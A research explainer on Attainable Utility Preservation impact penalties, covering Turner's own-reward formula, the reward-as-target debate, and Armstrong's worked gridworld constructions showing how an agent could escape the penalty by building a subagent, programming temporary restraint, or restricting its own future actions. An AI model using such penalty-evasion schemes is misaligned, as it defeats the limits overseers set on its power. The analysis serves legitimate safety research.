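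Designers could reward the intermediate steps instead. The reader worried that designers would reward only steps they already recognised as useful, so the agent would mostly do things a person would have thought of.

The paperclip workshop shows how much this matters. Work there carried no penalty only because the agent was paid in the same step. Suppose each payment comes one step later, and everything else stays the same:

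| Plan | Total reward | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Work in the small workshop for ever | 9 | $1.23\lambda$ |
| Expand, then work in the factory for ever | 81 | $11.1\lambda$ |

The last two plans both break even at a $\lambda$ of about 7.3. The agent does best by expanding when $\lambda$ is below that and by doing nothing when it is above. With the reward delayed by one step, no value of $\lambda$ makes ordinary work the best choice, whereas with immediate reward every value above 72 did.

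The buffer theorem explains why. Expanding has nine times the impact of ordinary work, which is close to the gap Turner wanted. But it also earns nine times the reward, so there is no buffer. An impact gap isn't enough if reasonable plans earn only a small share of the reward that catastrophic ones earn.

Krakovna had expected something like this. She thought a penalty based on the main reward would directly oppose that reward, so the agent would either do nothing or optimise $R$, depending on $\lambda$. She suggested testing this in an environment with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. Own-reward AUP would need to produce the first behaviour, instead of switching between the other two as $\lambda$ changed.

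The strawberry comes from a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. As Naiff and Goel describe it, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, "and do nothing else." The copying is far beyond current technology, so the AI has to be very capable, and the last condition makes it safe. Krakovna's version keeps that condition but doesn't require copying. Her version is also an easier test than the workshop, because taking over the world adds little reward once the strawberry is on the plate.

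### Turner's change of mind

At the end of the series, Turner gave a 65 per cent probability to the claim that, for superhuman agents, it is better to penalise gains in the agent's own AU than gains in other AUs. He gave only a 25 per cent probability that avoiding catastrophe has a simple closed-form solution. By January 2021, he thought that penalising the agent's average AU gain led to more sensible incentives than penalising gains in its own AU. He still suspected there was a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but said that equation 5 "isn't it".

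He used an analogy to explain what he had wanted. A walker standing 1,050 feet above sea level may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Similarly, the agent should be free to use roughly the resources it has, but face a serious penalty for gaining many more. He was pessimistic about finding a simple formula for this.

Going back to auxiliary rewards reopens the survival loophole, which Shah accepted. He thought auxiliary AUs were a good proxy for power except in very strange circumstances or when an agent was searching for ways around them, so they might be useful without being safe for a superintelligence. Auxiliary rewards still seem the better choice for now, since equation 5 has trouble even with harmless tasks that take several steps.

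Later designs have also used auxiliary measures. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds its penalty from many auxiliary scores and adjusts the penalty weight during use. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an objective with five ranked parts for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. One part penalizes changes in auxiliary utilities.

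### Reward as a goal

All of this assumes the agent tries to maximise the reward in the formula. Turner rejected that assumption in a 2022 essay, and the February post now opens with a note calling it a misconception. He argued that reward is a signal that changes an agent during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about putting rubbish in bins, without caring about the reward itself.

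If so, equation 5 can't guarantee much about a trained agent. The bound $V^*_R \geq V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ still holds, but it compares the best possible policies for two reward functions, and the agent may not be trying to follow either. Training with the penalty might teach the agent to avoid gaining power, but the agent could also learn a narrower habit that fails in a new situation.

The perfect planner in the February post is different, because Turner assumed that it maximises its reward. His essay was mainly about common training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, and he accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would pursue reward. So the fourth premise holds for the agent he imagined in 2020, but it may not hold for the agents people train.

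Others think Turner went too far. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued to him that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner now thinks it more likely than he once did that a system will pursue reward directly, partly because language models already learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn them into reward maximisers.

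In October 2024, Turner wrote that he remembered his work on impact measures fondly, but that it had not yet mattered for artificial general intelligence. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it came from models that first learned language and human concepts. A cleaning robot run by such a model would probably know that people don't want their vases broken, though it might still break one by misjudging the effects of its actions. He thought AUP might one day help train AI agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions, but added that perhaps asking them to check would be enough.

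## How an agent could escape the penalty through a subagent or by restricting itself

Even an agent that does maximise the reward in the formula might get round the penalty by building another agent. AUP measures only what the first agent could achieve, so the second can gain power without affecting the measurement. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on low-impact AI, developed this objection in a series of posts in February 2020 and put the results together on 24 February in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Turner's post on superhuman agents, published three days later, answers the objection and includes in its appendix a rejoinder that Armstrong sent him privately.

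### Armstrong's gridworld

A robot on a board can move one square at a time, do nothing, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three loose parts nearby fit together to make a second robot, the subagent, which can do everything the first one can. The primary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The auxiliary reward, used for the penalty, is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so its AU for the auxiliary reward is $\gamma^8$.

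Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which equations 1 and 5 both use, the agent can escape as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. Its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its AU for the auxiliary reward is the same whether it adds a part or waits.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs. The two idle turns keep the subagent out of the way of an agent heading for the red button, so the AU still doesn't change.
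3. It does nothing for ever. The formula now compares waiting with waiting, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

In more complicated worlds, the subagent's program can depend on the agent's behaviour. The subagent helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep the agent's AU the same if the agent pursues the auxiliary reward, and can act freely otherwise. The agent never pursues the auxiliary reward, so the restriction never applies. The watching machine in the survival loophole worked in the same way.

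The agent has to write the program early and make it hard to change. A nearly finished subagent that it could still reprogram would be a tool for reaching the red button, and might raise the agent's attainable utility (AU).

An earlier post in the series, *Appendix*, shows the gain in power more clearly. The robot has to travel down a very long corridor to the blue button. Alcoves in the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on. Teleporting is the only way to reach the red button, so the agent's AU for the auxiliary reward depends on its distance from a teleporter. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never gains the power to teleport. But if it has the parts for a subagent, it can build one and stand still while the subagent walks to a teleporter and jumps to the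 blue button.

A reader asked why the agent would be rewarded when the subagent pressed the button. Armstrong had assumed that any robot could press it, but he said that if the agent itself had to be there, the subagent could carry it to the button.

### Comparing with never having acted

The trick works less well if the formula compares the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing for the whole episode. The subagent exists only in the actual world, so the two worlds differ even if the agent does nothing now.

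In the first gridworld, this baseline keeps the comparison fixed at $\gamma^8$. If the formula penalises only increases, the agent has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, so it can't use the short corridor to the blue button and has to take a 28-turn route instead. A subagent can use the corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns, so building one is worthwhile if that takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five turns of building, the subagent earns $0.9^{14}$, or about 0.23, while the agent would earn $0.9^{28}$, or about 0.05, by taking the long route itself.

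The subagent can pass right beside the red button without raising the penalty, because the penalty depends on how quickly the *agent* could get the auxiliary reward, and that would still take the agent eight turns. This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could shout "go south" and the subagent would obey, the agent's AU would jump to $\gamma$.

But the subagent is still somewhat constrained. If the only short route ran over the red button, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting for the subagent to reach it, so the agent's AU and the penalty would both rise as the subagent approached. The subagent only has to avoid pressing the red button, whereas the agent has to avoid even becoming able to press it. In the teleporter world, the subagent could therefore still learn to teleport.

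Adding the subagent's own AU to the penalty, an obvious repair, would require the formula to recognise subagents, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could define them. He imagined replacing the subagent with a boulder that rolls past the red button and lands on the blue one. The boulder does the same job as a robot with a fixed program, but it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south.

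### Looking further ahead

In the comments on another of Armstrong's posts, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a reader argued that a comparison over several steps, like full AUP's, should catch the subagent, because it includes whatever the subagent does while the agent waits after building it. Armstrong replied that the longer comparison in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with the whole-episode one from the moment the subagent exists. That leaves the subagent with the partial restrictions just described.

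The reader proposed choosing auxiliary rewards that any subagent would be bound to trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before the agent built it. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely. Designers will set $\lambda$ low enough for the agent to do something useful, and building a subagent that carefully controls the agent's AUs may be the way to do it with the smallest penalty.

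The reader agreed that the agent could have an incentive to build a subagent, and gave the example of a car on a winding road. The formula can penalise the agent for steering at every bend, and building a subagent would let it avoid those repeated penalties.

### Why penalties on lost power hold up better

Armstrong then considered a penalty on decreases in AU, still using the whole-episode baseline. In a new layout, the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and has to give its own legs to the subagent. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer reach the red button, so its AU falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero and it incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders, but then it does keep the ability to have the button pressed.

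The difference between gains and losses has a simple explanation. Let $v(\pi,\pi')$ be the auxiliary reward that results when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the subagent follows $\pi'$. The subagent's program fixes its response $\sigma(\pi)$ to each thing the agent might do. The formula measures the left-hand side below, while the right-hand side is what the pair could achieve if both pursued the auxiliary reward:

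$$\max_{\pi} v(\pi,\sigma(\pi)) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi,\pi'} v(\pi,\pi').$$

If the left-hand side hasn't fallen below the baseline, the right-hand side can't have either, so a penalty on losses still protects the pair's abilities. A penalty on gains limits only the left-hand side, so the right-hand side can be far higher.

Relative reachability, which penalises only losses, therefore survives under the whole-episode baseline. So does the 2015 proposal to track billions of unrelated facts about the world, because a change in those facts counts no matter which machine causes it. Armstrong's results were:

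| What the formula penalises | Compared with waiting one step | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to facts about the world | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Lost ability | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Gained ability | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |

He thought this undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power. He was surprised that half of AUP survived, as he hadn't expected a rule against losing power to be so hard to evade. For keeping impact low, though, he would have preferred the rule against gaining power to survive instead. The surviving half doesn't help Equation 5, which penalises only gains, measured against one step of waiting.

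### The exchange over the agent's own reward

Turner expected own-reward AUP to remove the reason for building a subagent. He argued that a subagent could cancel the penalty only by making acting no better for $R$ than waiting in every future state, which would defeat the agent's purpose in gaining power. He acknowledged that the agent might build a subagent to smooth out small changes in its AU during harmless plans, but saw easier ways to do that than creating an all-powerful machine.

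Armstrong replied privately that the subagent needs to restrain the agent only briefly, a point that a commenter called Ofer had raised first. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever without penalty while the subagent pursues $R$, so the agent only has to avoid the penalty while building the subagent.

Suppose building the subagent takes $N$ turns. The agent first writes a program with two cases. If the agent finishes in $N$ turns, the subagent will restrain it for one turn and then maximise $R$. If the agent finishes in $N+1$ turns, the subagent will maximise $R$ at once. On any turn, the agent can keep building or pause, and the subagent will start maximising $R$ at the same time either way.

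To check this, let $G$ be the agent's AU for $R$ once the subagent is free, and suppose there is no reward before then. With $k$ turns of building left, the agent's AU after each choice is:

- Build: $k-1$ more turns of building and one of restraint, so $F(s,a) = \gamma^k G$.
- Pause: $k$ more turns of building and no restraint, so $F(s,\varnothing) = \gamma^k G$.

The numerator of equation 5 is therefore zero. But the denominator can be zero too, because if building is the best plan for $R$ and pausing is just as good, then doing nothing is also optimal. In that case, Turner's rule is that the agent does nothing. It would pause, use up its spare turn, and then incur the flat penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$ for each remaining turn of building. Armstrong assumed only that building the subagent was *close* to optimal, which matters because the denominator stays above zero only if some other action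 is better.

A small change to the plan provides one. On every turn of building, the agent adds one more turn of restraint to the program. It could do better on $R$ by leaving that turn out, so the denominator is positive. Adding the turn makes building exactly as good as waiting, so the numerator is zero.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 3$ and $G = 100$, the slower plan starts the subagent after six turns instead of three and is worth $0.9^6 \times 100$, or about 53, with no penalty. Building at full speed would be worth about $73 - 3\lambda$, so raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ above about 6.6 makes the slower plan better for the agent.

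Turner's argument fails here because the restraint is temporary. The agent's AU for $R$ rises to 100 while it waits for the subagent to start, but the formula measures no gain over waiting. The agent also doesn't need to get the balance exactly right, because Equation 5 ignores decreases. Adding too much restraint takes extra time but brings no penalty.

The trick needs some strong assumptions. The subagent's work has to count towards $R$, and the agent must be able to build something far more useful than itself. The restraint also has to be binding, because if the agent could easily remove it later, its AU would already include that option. One reader asked how an agent under a heavy penalty would get the ability to build a subagent. Armstrong replied that the agent has this ability from the start, because its potential power includes everything its best plan could lead to.

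These arguments rest on examples and algebra, not experiments. Armstrong considered the construction stage the easiest part of his argument to criticise. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. He thought a superintelligence could manage this because a person had already found programs that worked in simple worlds, and nobody had proved it impossible. That makes the danger plausible, but the lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that the trick works in general.

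### Escaping without a subagent

Armstrong made a more general point in the illustrated post: wherever a penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions." This doesn't require a subagent. If the agent in the first gridworld could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight down the short corridor without raising its AU for the red button, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

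Armstrong compared this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast to sail past the sirens. The restriction barely hinders the agent, because it rules out only actions the agent never meant to take. A subagent only adds finer control over which restrictions apply. In the extreme case, the agent sits in a box inside a subagent that would obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The subagent is then the same agent with fewer restrictions.

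Forbidding the agent to delete its options wouldn't solve this. As *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* points out, the agent could instead put its future self in a state where some actions are impossible in practice. For example, a robot that can't edit its list of actions could still break its own legs.

Another reader suggested that the problem might come from the standard model of an agent, in which the agent has a fixed set of actions and makes its decisions outside the environment it acts on. A real machine is part of its environment and can change itself. Turner found this explanation plausible, so he thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution, though he said he hadn't thought very hard about one. He was also unsure how a change inside the agent would appear in the formal model. If it didn't appear at all, an agent following an optimal policy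 couldn't predict any benefit from making it.

Work on agents that accept shutdown faces a similar difficulty, since an agent that lets people switch it off might still build a subagent that doesn't. According to one recent proposal, this is hard to rule out, but people would probably notice, because the proposed agents wouldn't give up anything to build such subagents secretly.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that self-restriction undermines AUP, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive for it. He counted the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems with equation 5. He was still optimistic in the February post, though. He thought the redesign had closed many loopholes and that the remaining problem was a flaw in how the formula measured inaction.

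He also pointed out that critics had repeatedly announced a fatal problem with AUP that turned out to be a fixable design choice. Citing Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from the record so far, he said he would be surprised if this problem were the one that couldn't be solved. He granted that it had remained unsolved through all the other improvements, and that this was evidence it was harder, but he didn't think the evidence was strong.

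The record is less reassuring if the earlier problems had a common cause. After years of building and breaking impact measures, Armstrong suspected that they all failed for the same reason, though he couldn't say what it was. He hoped AUP could be made to work for a superintelligence, but expected that it wouldn't.
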